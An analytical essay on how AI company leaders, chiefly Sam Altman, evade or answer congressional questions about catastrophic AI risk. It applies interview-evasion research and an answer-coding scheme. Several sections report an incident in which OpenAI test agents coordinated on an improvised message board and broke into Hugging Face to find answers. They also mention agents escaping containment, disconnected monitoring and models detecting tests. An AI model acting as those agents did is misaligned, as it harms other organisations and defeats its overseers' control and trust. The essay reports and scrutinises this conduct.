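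Paxman's persistence may have been partly an accident. PressThink's *Viewer's Guide to Jeremy Paxman pursuing an answer from Michael Howard* (2014) notes reports that he had to stretch out the interview and had nothing else to ask. He repeated the question for about one minute and 45 seconds, a third of the time a House member gets with a witness.

### Making an evasion look like an answer

Few interviewers keep repeating a question, so a speaker who dodges it smoothly may get away with it. In *Answers and evasions*, the sociologist Steven Clayman (2001) examined more than 100 British and American news interviews to see how people avoid questions. Some resist openly, for example by asking permission to make another point or saying that they never comment on such matters, while others hide the change of subject.

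Speakers can hide an evasion by repeating words from the question. An interviewer asked the union leader Arthur Scargill to explain the difference between his Marxism and a colleague's Communism. Scargill began "The difference is", but then complained that the press called him a Marxist when he had never called himself that. Speakers can also change the question. When Ted Koppel asked the presidential candidate Gary Hart whether he had had an affair with Donna Rice, Hart answered the broader question of whether he had always been faithful in 29 years of marriage, and admitted that he had not.

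The subtlest way to evade a question is to narrow a denial. In 1995 an interviewer asked John Deutch, the US deputy secretary of defense, whether American troops had been exposed to chemical weapons in the Gulf War. Deutch denied any "widespread" use. When the interviewer asked about any use at all, he denied "offensive" use, and when asked about accidental exposure, he again denied that it was widespread. Clayman points out that an admission could have exposed the government to lawsuits, while a flat denial might have been impossible to support. An AI company that denies any "serious" incident may be choosing that word for the same reasons.

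A speaker can also avoid a question about the future by calling it hypothetical. In a 1988 debate, journalists asked the vice-presidential candidate Dan Quayle what he would do first if he suddenly became president. He said he would pray and call a meeting, then talked about his qualifications. Pressed again, he said it would be improper to discuss a hypothetical situation. Tom Brokaw replied that this situation was the reason they were there. Questions about catastrophic risk are nearly always hypothetical too, so a witness can make the same objection to almost any of them.

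Clayman's study explains how people evade questions but does not measure how often they do. He calls a response evasive only if the people in the interview treat it as inadequate, whereas Bull applies his own definition. Clayman's approach avoids imposing an outsider's standard, but, as he acknowledges, an interviewer may notice an evasion and let it pass to keep the conversation moving. This probably happens often in hearings, where time is short.

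### When listeners notice

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton ran four experiments to find out when audiences notice that a speaker has answered a different question. People watched or heard a mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. The researchers varied the question he was asked, then had people pick that question from four options.

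In the first experiment, with 333 people, 85% correctly identified the question when it had been about health care, which the speaker answered, but only 45% did when it had been about illegal drugs, which the speaker dodged. The gap partly reflects guesswork, because someone who has forgotten the question can work it out from a genuine answer. Attention also made a large difference. Among those who heard the dodge, 69% remembered the question if the researchers had told them to check whether the speakers answered, compared with 25%, no better than chance, if they had been told to consider whether they liked the speakers.

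The second experiment, with 243 people, added a question about the War on Terror. Of those who heard it, 70% remembered it, compared with 54% for the question about drugs, and they liked and trusted the speaker less. Listeners did not like or trust the speaker less for dodging to a similar subject. In the third experiment, with 275 people, listeners rated a speaker who fluently answered the wrong question higher than one who hesitantly answered the right one, at 3.24 out of 6 compared with 2.78.

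If a legislator asks about extinction and an executive talks fluently about fraud or job losses, the audience may well miss the switch, because all three are AI risks. In the fourth experiment, with 288 people, displaying the question on the screen during the answer raised the share who correctly recalled the question after a dodge from 39% to 88%. A written question for the record has much the same effect, since anyone reading the reply can see what the legislator asked. But a vague caption such as "AI safety" could make a dodge easier, because it fits both the question and the off-topic answer.

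### Teaching computers to recognise evasion

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect evasion automatically. The competition is based on a dataset the researchers introduced in 2024, which contains about 3,450 questions and answers from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. They used ChatGPT to split questions with several parts, then had three trained people check the results and label each answer under an expert's supervision.

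The annotators chose from nine labels, which *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) sets out in three groups:

- A *clear reply* gives the information explicitly.
- An *ambivalent reply* is implicit, too general or partial, or it dodges or deflects the question.
- A *clear non-reply* declines to answer, claims ignorance or asks for clarification.

*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59% of answers in the training data were ambivalent, 31% were clear replies and 10% were clear non-replies, so the presidents rarely refused openly. The 31% is lower than Bull's reply rates, but the two are not directly comparable because the categories and questions differ.

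The annotators often disagreed about the finer labels. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a κ of 0.64 for the three groups but only 0.48 for the nine labels. Most of the disagreement involved ambivalent answers; annotators almost always agreed on whether an answer was a clear reply or a clear non-reply (κ = 0.97).

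Computer programs also have difficulty telling answers from evasions. The competition used the F1 score, which falls when a program gives a label wrongly or misses an answer that deserves it. Scores were averaged across the labels so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The best entry scored 0.89 for the three groups and 0.68 for the nine labels. GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt scored 0.74 and 0.50, according to *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Newer models may do better, but the scoring was generous because a label counted as correct if it matched any annotator's choice.

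Programs like these could search thousands of pages of testimony for answers worth reading closely. They may be less reliable on congressional hearings, because the competition used only presidential interviews. *PolERo* (2026) has since added 3,574 labelled answers from Romanian politics, which will help show how well the methods work beyond presidential interviews. Thomas and colleagues warn against using a program's labels alone as evidence about a politician or treating them as a test of honesty.

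### A coding scheme for answers about catastrophic risk

Together, these studies suggest a way to classify what AI leaders tell legislators. Before reading a reply, a researcher splits the question into its parts and notes what information would answer each one. The researcher then reads the whole reply, because some people take several sentences to reach the point, and judges only whether it supplies that information. The researcher needs other evidence to judge whether the reply is true or whether the speaker meant to evade.

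The examples below all respond to the question "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction?"

| Code | Rule and example | Where two coders might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Gives the information in as much detail as the question requires: "About 5%." | "Very unlikely" is direct if the question wanted a judgement, but partial if it wanted a number. |
| Partial answer | Gives enough of the information to rule out some possible answers: "Higher than the risk from nuclear war." | One coder may think a hint rules something out when another does not. |
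| Smaller risk in place of the one asked about | Assesses a lesser harm and not the one in the question: "I worry most about fraud." | An engineered pandemic could be a lesser harm or a route to extinction. |
| Policy proposal in place of an assessment | Recommends action when the question asked what is true or likely: "We need a federal testing agency." | A call for emergency powers to shut models down may imply that the danger is high. |
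| General admission | Accepts that the risk is real or serious but gives no probability or plan: "We take these risks very seriously." | "We have a team working on it" may or may not count as a plan. |
| Refusal | Openly declines to give the information: "I'm not going to put a number on it." | "Nobody can estimate that" may be a refusal or a sincere answer. |

The code for a reply depends on the question. If a legislator asks what Congress should do, a policy proposal is a direct answer. When a reply fits several codes, coders can record them all but count it under the most informative one, so an executive who gives a figure and then recommends a law has still answered directly. "I don't know" belongs with the refusals because the speaker openly gives no answer, but coders need to mark it separately because it may be honest.

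Howard's replies show how hard borderline cases can be to code. He eventually told Paxman that he had given Lewis his opinion "in strong language". One coder might call this a partial answer, since Howard admits to some pressure. Another might say it gives no information about a threat, which was all Paxman had asked about. Two people should therefore code every reply separately, publish their kappa and list the cases where they disagreed.

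Researchers also need to code the questions. Bull's 2001 figures suggest that an executive who faces hostile questions will seem more evasive than one who gets friendly questions, even if both are equally candid. A fair comparison between two leaders would use questions that were about equally damaging to answer.

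## What leaders have told legislators about catastrophic risk

Between May 2023 and August 2026, members of Congress asked Altman or his company the fifteen questions coded below. Each concerns dangerous AI systems or the rules for them, and both the question and the substance of the answer are public. The sample is small, was selected for relevance, and covers only one company and one legislature. No second coder has checked the codes. The sample can show how particular answers came about, but not how often executives evade questions or whether Altman evades them more than his rivals do.

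### Altman's biggest nightmare

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises AI companies. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he immediately added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare. He then asked Altman to name his biggest nightmare and say whether he shared the concern about jobs.

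When Altman wrote the sentence in a February 2015 blog post, he had in mind the danger that superhuman AI could kill everyone, not its effect on jobs. He wrote in the post that an engineered virus was a more certain danger but was unlikely to kill everyone.

At the hearing, Blumenthal asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the senator's concern about jobs. Altman answered only the question about jobs. He expected a significant effect but thought it very difficult to predict. He said GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was a tool and not a creature, and was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. It would fully automate some jobs, he said, but he was optimistic about the ones that would replace them. Job loss is a smaller risk than the one described in the quotation, and Altman did not say whether that larger risk was his biggest nightmare.

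Blumenthal himself did much to shift the subject from extinction to jobs. He misinterpreted Altman's 2015 quotation, brought up the smaller risk to jobs and asked an easy question straight after a hard one, so Altman could talk about jobs at length without seeming to change the subject. To correct him, Altman would have had to contradict a friendly senator in public and raise the subject of extinction himself. Altman was still responsible for letting the misreading stand, because he knew what he had meant and the question about his nightmare was open-ended.

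Blumenthal then turned to the other witnesses. Marcus ended his answer about jobs by saying he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. He said Altman had "never told us what his worst fear actually is", and he thought it was relevant to find out. Blumenthal asked if Altman cared to respond, without repeating the question.

Altman first returned to the subject of jobs. He then said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". This admission is so general that it could equally describe an engineered pandemic, a loss of control or mass unemployment, though it sounds complete because it begins with Marcus's phrase, "worst fear".

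Blumenthal thanked Altman and said he hoped other companies would follow his example. The next questioner, the Republican Josh Hawley, asked about elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Altman had mostly avoided specifics about his worst fear, and that the senators had been more polite than in past hearings with technology executives. Two weeks later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that named extinction as a risk of AI and compared it with pandemics and nuclear war. He was evidently willing to speak of extinction in public, so he might well have done so at the hearing if a senator had asked a second question.

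Lindsey Graham, another Republican, got clearer answers with shorter questions. He asked whether companies should need a licence to build tools like OpenAI's, and Altman said yes. He asked whether an agency should be able to take the licence away, and Altman said it clearly should.

Graham then turned to warfare and asked Altman whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman replied that "we shouldn't allow that", which stated a policy view but didn't answer the question. When Graham asked, "Well, can it be done?", Altman said, "Sure."

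Altman agreed with Graham about licences, but Montgomery did not want a new agency. She kept trying to qualify her answers while Graham talked over her, and eventually said that some tools might need a licence. A researcher who coded only these few minutes would find Altman much more candid than Montgomery, although Graham's questions were far more awkward for her.

### Ten questions on paper

After the hearing, four senators sent Altman ten written questions, which he answered on 22 June. None was about extinction or loss of control. Blumenthal, who had quoted the line about the threat to humanity, asked how AI companies should pay artists and journalists for their work.

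John Kennedy, a Republican, came closest to the subject when he asked for a list of the evaluations OpenAI used to look for dangerous capabilities. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, the document OpenAI had published about that model's risks, and gave the page numbers. This answered the question directly, though only for one model. Altman could not easily have given this much detail aloud, since the details of the evaluations run from page 4 to page 20.

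Kennedy also asked for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release. Altman instead described a process in which a safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. He said OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risky category. At other times it relied on a broader judgement that its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point.

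This answer is partial because it only implies that OpenAI had no fixed list of tests. Kennedy would probably have found a direct statement of that more useful than the page of description he received. The printed record lists no second round of written questions in which he might have asked for one.

Written answers are also easy to reuse. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked which specific guardrails or regulations OpenAI supported. Altman gave him the same five paragraphs, word for word, that he had given Kennedy in reply to a broader question about what Congress should consider. In them, Altman did support specific measures, namely registration, disclosure and licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. He compared the licences to those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that licence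 holders might have to assess a model's risks before deploying it.

### Amodei on biology

Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023 with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The hearing's subject was "Principles for Regulation" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023).

In his prepared testimony, Amodei sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive and put most weight on biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or with a search engine. He thought there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to supply that knowledge, which would let many more people carry out a large attack. He also warned that, in the longer term, systems that act by themselves might become difficult to control and could, at the extreme, threaten all of humanity.

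The scheme has no code for unrequested warnings, but this one was much more specific than a general admission. It described how the harm would happen and gave a date by which senators could check the forecast. The forecast has proved fairly accurate. Less than two years later, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards because it could not rule out this danger in a new model. In June 2026, Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed a public letter asking Congress for more safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

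Amodei's testimony was less specific about loss of control, for which he gave no date or probability. He also had the advantage of a prepared text. Altman had spoken generally about serious risks in his opening statement in May, but he was improvising when Blumenthal asked about his nightmare. Their words therefore suggest that they chose to emphasise different things, but are weaker evidence of how each would respond under pressure.

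### The forum without a transcript

Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed forums on AI. Altman, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg attended the first, in September. The eighth, on 6 December 2023, dealt with "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", the subject that Blumenthal had raised and dropped. Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, and OpenAI sent Aleksander Madry, who led its work on preparing for catastrophic risks.

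Only the participants' prepared statements are public, so nobody outside the room can tell what the senators asked, whether they pressed anyone, or whether Kaplan and Madry gave fuller answers than their chief executives gave in public. In a 2024 report that came out of the forums, Schumer's bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguarding it. Congress has done little to follow up on the report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

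In 2024 several senators sent OpenAI a letter, which Sen. Schatz's office published. They asked whether the company let independent experts test its systems before release, how it protected whistleblowers, and whether it would commit to making its next foundation model available to government agencies for testing.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied, and according to NDTV the company promised not to enforce agreements that stopped current and former employees from criticising it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Altman then wrote on social media that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, and the two organisations signed one that August.

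These were useful commitments, and the senators obtained them without a hearing. It probably helped that they mostly asked yes-or-no questions about things the company controlled. It also helped that former employees had just complained publicly about the agreements and OpenAI was eager to repair its reputation.

### What happened to the licence

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his prepared statement, quoted in Fortune (2025), he said the future of AGI could be "almost unimaginably bright", but only if an American-led version prevailed over an authoritarian one. He said this would take more chips, data, energy and supercomputers. Fortune found the senators deferential by the standards of such hearings.

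The other witnesses were executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Axios (2025) reported that all four witnesses pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support. The panel included no independent scientist to point out what Altman had left out, as Marcus had done two years earlier.

When the discussion turned to making companies obtain government approval before they release powerful AI, Altman said this would be "disastrous" for America's lead. That is a direct answer, and it contradicts what he had told Graham under oath. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, set the two statements side by side. Altman, or his company, has taken these positions:

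| Date and setting | Position |
|---|---|
| May 2023, answering Graham | A licence for tools like OpenAI's, and an agency that can revoke it |
| June 2023, written answers | Registration, disclosure and licensing for future models that go beyond those already shown to be safe |
| May 2025, Commerce Committee | Requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| September 2026, OpenAI's public proposal | Mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports |

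The licensing that Altman suggested in 2023 amounted to prior approval, though a defender might say that licensing a company is different from approving each of its models. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capability. A company that needs a licence to release a model needs approval before releasing it.

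Altman could also have changed his mind for good reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry in January 2025, and two years of attempts had shown lawmakers how hard it is to write good AI rules. But his view also moved in the same direction as that of the senators he was addressing. In 2023 Durbin had marvelled at companies that came to the Senate and pleaded for regulation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, observed a notable shift in the stance of some industry leaders, including Altman. By then Republicans ran the Senate and were mostly looking for rules to remove. It is hard to tell from the outside which explanation is right, but a senator could have read Altman's 2023 answer back to him and asked which fact had changed it.

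OpenAI's latest position is closer to the first position than to the third. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory rules, arguing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). The proposals in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) include testing standards and independent assessments, but not a licence that an agency could revoke.

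### The breach of Hugging Face

By then OpenAI had to explain a failure during a test of its models' hacking skills. It had lowered some of its models' safeguards for the test, and the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to find the answers. About 1,200 agents coordinated on a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's own systems, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, gives the dates from OpenAI's account. The first message appeared on 12 May. The agents gained internet access on 26 May and administrator access to a company server on 26 June, then found and used Hugging Face credentials between 10 and 12 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach a day later. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board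 in late May, but OpenAI wrote that it did not understand the implications at the time.

Some of the first questioning took place in private. Mark Warner, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, invited Altman and Huang to his office in the last week of July. His spokesperson would not disclose the agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*. On 31 July the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, including its Republican chairman, Ogles (2026), asked OpenAI for a briefing. They wanted to understand how companies could make their test environments more secure, and worried that safeguards on AI models can hinder people defending a network.

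On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent Altman a public letter. In the letter, released by Rep. Casar's office (2026), they asked 23 questions, many with several parts, and called on OpenAI to publish the logs of the incident. Most of the questions were about dates, numbers and procedures, but in the seventh they asked whether OpenAI would "continue to pursue AI that could recursively improve itself" before it had guardrails to prevent a repeat.

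OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Two days later Casar (2026) wrote back that the response was "insufficient" and listed nine points that he thought it left open. This table codes six of the group's requests:

| What the members asked | What OpenAI replied | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the logs | Declined, and pointed to its own and outside reports | Refusal |
| What is OpenAI doing to prevent another incident? | It is building automated shutdown and will monitor its agents' actions and tools more closely | Direct answer |
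| Roughly how many times have the models got onto the internet without authorisation? | A footnote acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but gave no number | Partial answer |
| What happened in earlier tests in which monitoring was reportedly disconnected? | No reply | No code fits |
| Does OpenAI commit to guardrails that guarantee no repeat? | No reply | No code fits |
| Will it pursue self-improving AI before those guardrails exist? | No reply | No code fits |

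The plans for automated shutdown come from Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, and the refusal to hand over the logs comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The gaps come from Casar's letter. His list leaves out whatever OpenAI answered well, so the table makes the company look more evasive than a full coding of all 23 questions would. Casar is also the House sponsor of a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which OpenAI is trying to build, so he was unlikely to be satisfied with the company.

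The last three rows show a weakness in the coding scheme, which researchers developed from interviews. It would be awkward for a witness to say nothing, but a company replying to a long letter can skip a question and hope that nobody compares the two documents, though Casar did. Coding letters requires a seventh code for silence, separate from refusal, because a company that refuses to answer admits that it is withholding something.

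OpenAI may have had good reasons for withholding some of the material. Raw logs could show other attackers how to exploit the same flaws, or expose Hugging Face's data. The company also faced legal risk, because breaking into another firm's systems can be a federal crime and anything it published might be used in court. It could have addressed some of these concerns by giving a committee an edited copy in private. The concerns also do not explain why OpenAI gave no count of earlier incidents, which would have revealed no technical details.

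Legal caution is a weaker explanation for the silence about recursive self-improvement, because OpenAI was about to discuss the subject in public. Pachocki's essay appeared six days after the reply, and the company confirmed its plan for an automated AI researcher. Casar could infer that the answer to his question was probably yes. But he had asked for a commitment to put guardrails in place first, and neither the reply nor the essay contained one.

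Casar led a similar letter to Amodei after Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models hacked other companies without its knowledge (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). Anthropic also replied, but Rep. Casar's office (2026) judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had been as transparent as the members had asked.

### Two old questioners return

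Blumenthal and Hawley ran the May 2023 hearing together. On 9 September 2026, each wrote to Altman about the breach, with questions that were much harder to answer vaguely than those they had asked at the hearing.

The letter from Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) contains seven questions, with answers due on 24 September. Blumenthal, who in 2023 had asked about a nightmare and suggested what it might be, now asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He quoted an employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked how the company had overlooked nearly 20,000 messages that its agents appear to have posted on an abandoned German website. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations, and why it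 had released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that the model was "less monitorable".

Almost all of these questions call for a date, a list, or a yes or no. OpenAI could still avoid answering them, but readers of its reply would notice a missing date more easily than a failure to describe a nightmare.

Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had limited what METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that investigated the breach, could see. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that the investigators got data from a single week, but Casar wrote that they had six days of supervised access to records covering 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigators could not examine what the agents did on the message board in May.

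Hawley opened his investigation as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, so the law against false statements to Congress very probably covers OpenAI's reply to his letter. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that he demanded internal communications and technical records by 1 October. In the letter, which contained 16 questions, Hawley wrote that he would also look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", and cited Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Two researchers' posts on social media had thus brought extinction back into a Senate inquiry, three years after the subject was dropped at Blumenthal's hearing.

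Hawley mainly accused OpenAI of continuing to test its agents after it knew they were misbehaving. In a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unauthorised message boards, and that in early July its leaders rebuilt a compromised server and approved new tests "without understanding what the agents were doing". OpenAI's own account gives broadly the same sequence of events, but it presents the company's failure to grasp a warning sign as a mistake, while Hawley calls it reckless.

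He also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue". In a written answer to Durbin on a similar question in 2023, Altman said that AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users should each be responsible for the choices they control, because AI systems "respond to human-driven commands". That works reasonably well when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. It is little help with the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, and nobody told the agents to attack another company. By Altman's reasoning, most of the responsibility in such a case would fall on OpenAI.

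A third senator, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI responded to the senators' inquiries with a statement to reporters. It called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and a warning about increasingly capable AI, and said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The statement would be only a general admission if it were OpenAI's answer to Hawley, but the company may have told the senators more, and it is unclear whether Hawley or Blumenthal received a full reply.

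### What pressure achieved

The breach probably prompted more disclosure than any legislator did. OpenAI presented technical findings at a security conference on 6 August, four days before Casar's first letter, and published its main account on 26 August, along with METR's findings. Together, these covered much of the timeline that Casar's group had requested. OpenAI may have published so much partly because it expected Congress to ask, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and OpenAI's customers also needed an explanation.

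An incident helps legislators much less when they ask about the future. OpenAI described in detail what its agents had done in May, June and July, but did not say whether it would delay self-improving AI until it could prevent a repeat. Legislators are partly to blame. None of Casar's 23 questions and none of Blumenthal's seven asked how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is, so Altman has not had to give a number or refuse to give one in these exchanges.

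Follow-up questions worked when they were narrow. When Graham asked again whether a drone could select its own target, he got an answer at once. Blumenthal only invited Altman to respond to Marcus, so Altman could decide how much to add. Casar's second letter was the most thorough follow-up, going through OpenAI's reply point by point, but he had no power to make the company answer either letter.

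Documents helped legislators when they contained facts that a witness would have to accept or dispute. In 2023 Blumenthal had a single sentence from an old blog post and misread it. In 2026 he had an outside investigation, newspaper reports and OpenAI's disclosures about Astra, so he could ask about particular weeks and websites. The record does not yet show that these more specific questions have drawn better answers.

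Written questions had mixed results. Kennedy received a long technical document that Altman could not have summarised in a seven-minute round, and the senators who wrote in 2024 obtained promises they could later check. But Durbin received an answer that OpenAI had also sent to someone else, and Casar received no answer to some of his questions. Letters work best when someone checks the reply against the questions and can then follow up in person. Casar and other members sought that chance on the day of his first letter to OpenAI, when they asked the Speaker of the House for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Rep. Casar's office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026)).

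The leaders gave all fifteen answers voluntarily, but other authorities now have stronger tools for getting answers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market, which gives companies a strong reason to answer its questions fully.

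Congress may soon apply more pressure. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported in November that Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee, was preparing hearings on AI. Government investigators had found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would all draft a plan for a terrorist attack in the United States when prompted. Hawley's subcommittee is part of that committee, so Hassan can continue his investigation or let it lapse. If she calls Altman as a witness, a senator could ask him whether OpenAI will build self-improving AI before it has the guardrails, and repeat the question if he doesn't answer.

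## Where public answers differ from plans, lobbying and disclosures

Legislators can compare what an executive tells them with the company's research plans, its lobbyists' requests, and its reports to investors or to the people its systems have harmed. A difference does not always mean the executive was dishonest. He may have changed his mind, or may support the aim of a bill but object to its details. The company may also have trade secrets to protect, or an investigation to finish before it can say more. Comparing dates helps show which explanation fits.

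### OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

On a public livestream in October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he called these goals the "core thrust of our research program".

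Members of Congress who asked OpenAI about its plans were told less. In August 2026 Casar's group asked whether the company would pursue self-improving AI before it had better guardrails, and OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not address the question. On 6 September OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which said the company had met the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second. Trade secrets cannot explain the earlier omission, since the company was about to publish the plan. An unfinished investigation cannot explain it either, because the members had asked about the future.

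OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a lot of help. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

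OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. It also says that building an automated researcher is different from pursuing rapid self-improvement, which it does not necessarily favour. These statements would have been a fairly candid answer to Casar's question, although OpenAI still did not promise to have the guardrails first.

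In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. It later published figures on its computing power for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. In the week after new restrictions began on 7 August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers used 17.2% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

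OpenAI had therefore slowed one model while its research as a whole used nearly as much computing power as before. The company drew much the same lesson, writing that when new controls arrive, computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The two-week pause after the Hugging Face breach was more substantial. This kind of training dropped sharply, and most of the Astra computing during those weeks went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI chose to publish all this, and outsiders would not otherwise know it.

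Daniel Kokotajlo described the same plan much more bluntly to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. He used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI, left in 2024 partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and now leads the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing each other to superintelligence and plan to get there by automating AI research. He thought they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

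OpenAI confirms the central fact in Kokotajlo's account, and its own target is nine months earlier than the date to which he gives even odds. They disagree about what would happen next. Kokotajlo said people at such a company would be like the board of directors of a firm whose staff were all AIs, and would depend on explanations the AIs had written. He expects misalignment to become harder to notice, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and their written reasoning is becoming less informative. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had recently written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

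Kokotajlo also suggested a way to check whether the companies mean what they say about pacing. He cited estimates that each uses around half of its computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting this to, for example, 10%. If the companies were really slowing down, he said, their progress towards automated research would visibly slow too. A company might reasonably keep the division of its computing power secret from rivals, but it could still show the figures to a government inspector in confidence.

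### What Anthropic told investors about staying ahead

In its March 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. A month later, TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day. Anthropic also predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

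Anthropic may have been sincere in both the essay and the pitch, since it believes that a careful company has to be at the frontier to make it safer. But readers of the essay would have thought the company wanted to keep up with the frontier for research, while investors heard that the leading companies might stay ahead permanently. That prediction has not come true so far, as the leading companies' models are still close in capability.

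A similar difference appeared in 2026. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, a passage that *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes sceptically. Three days earlier, the company had confidentially submitted a draft *S-1* (Anthropic, 2026), the document an American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The public version followed on 26 October.

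According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's main business plan is "closing the loop", and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In a June essay, Anthropic used the same phrase for a possible future in which AI agents can build and train models by themselves, and warned that this might increase the risk of people losing control. Investors and the public therefore heard about the same plan, but the essay gave much more attention to the reasons for being able to stop.

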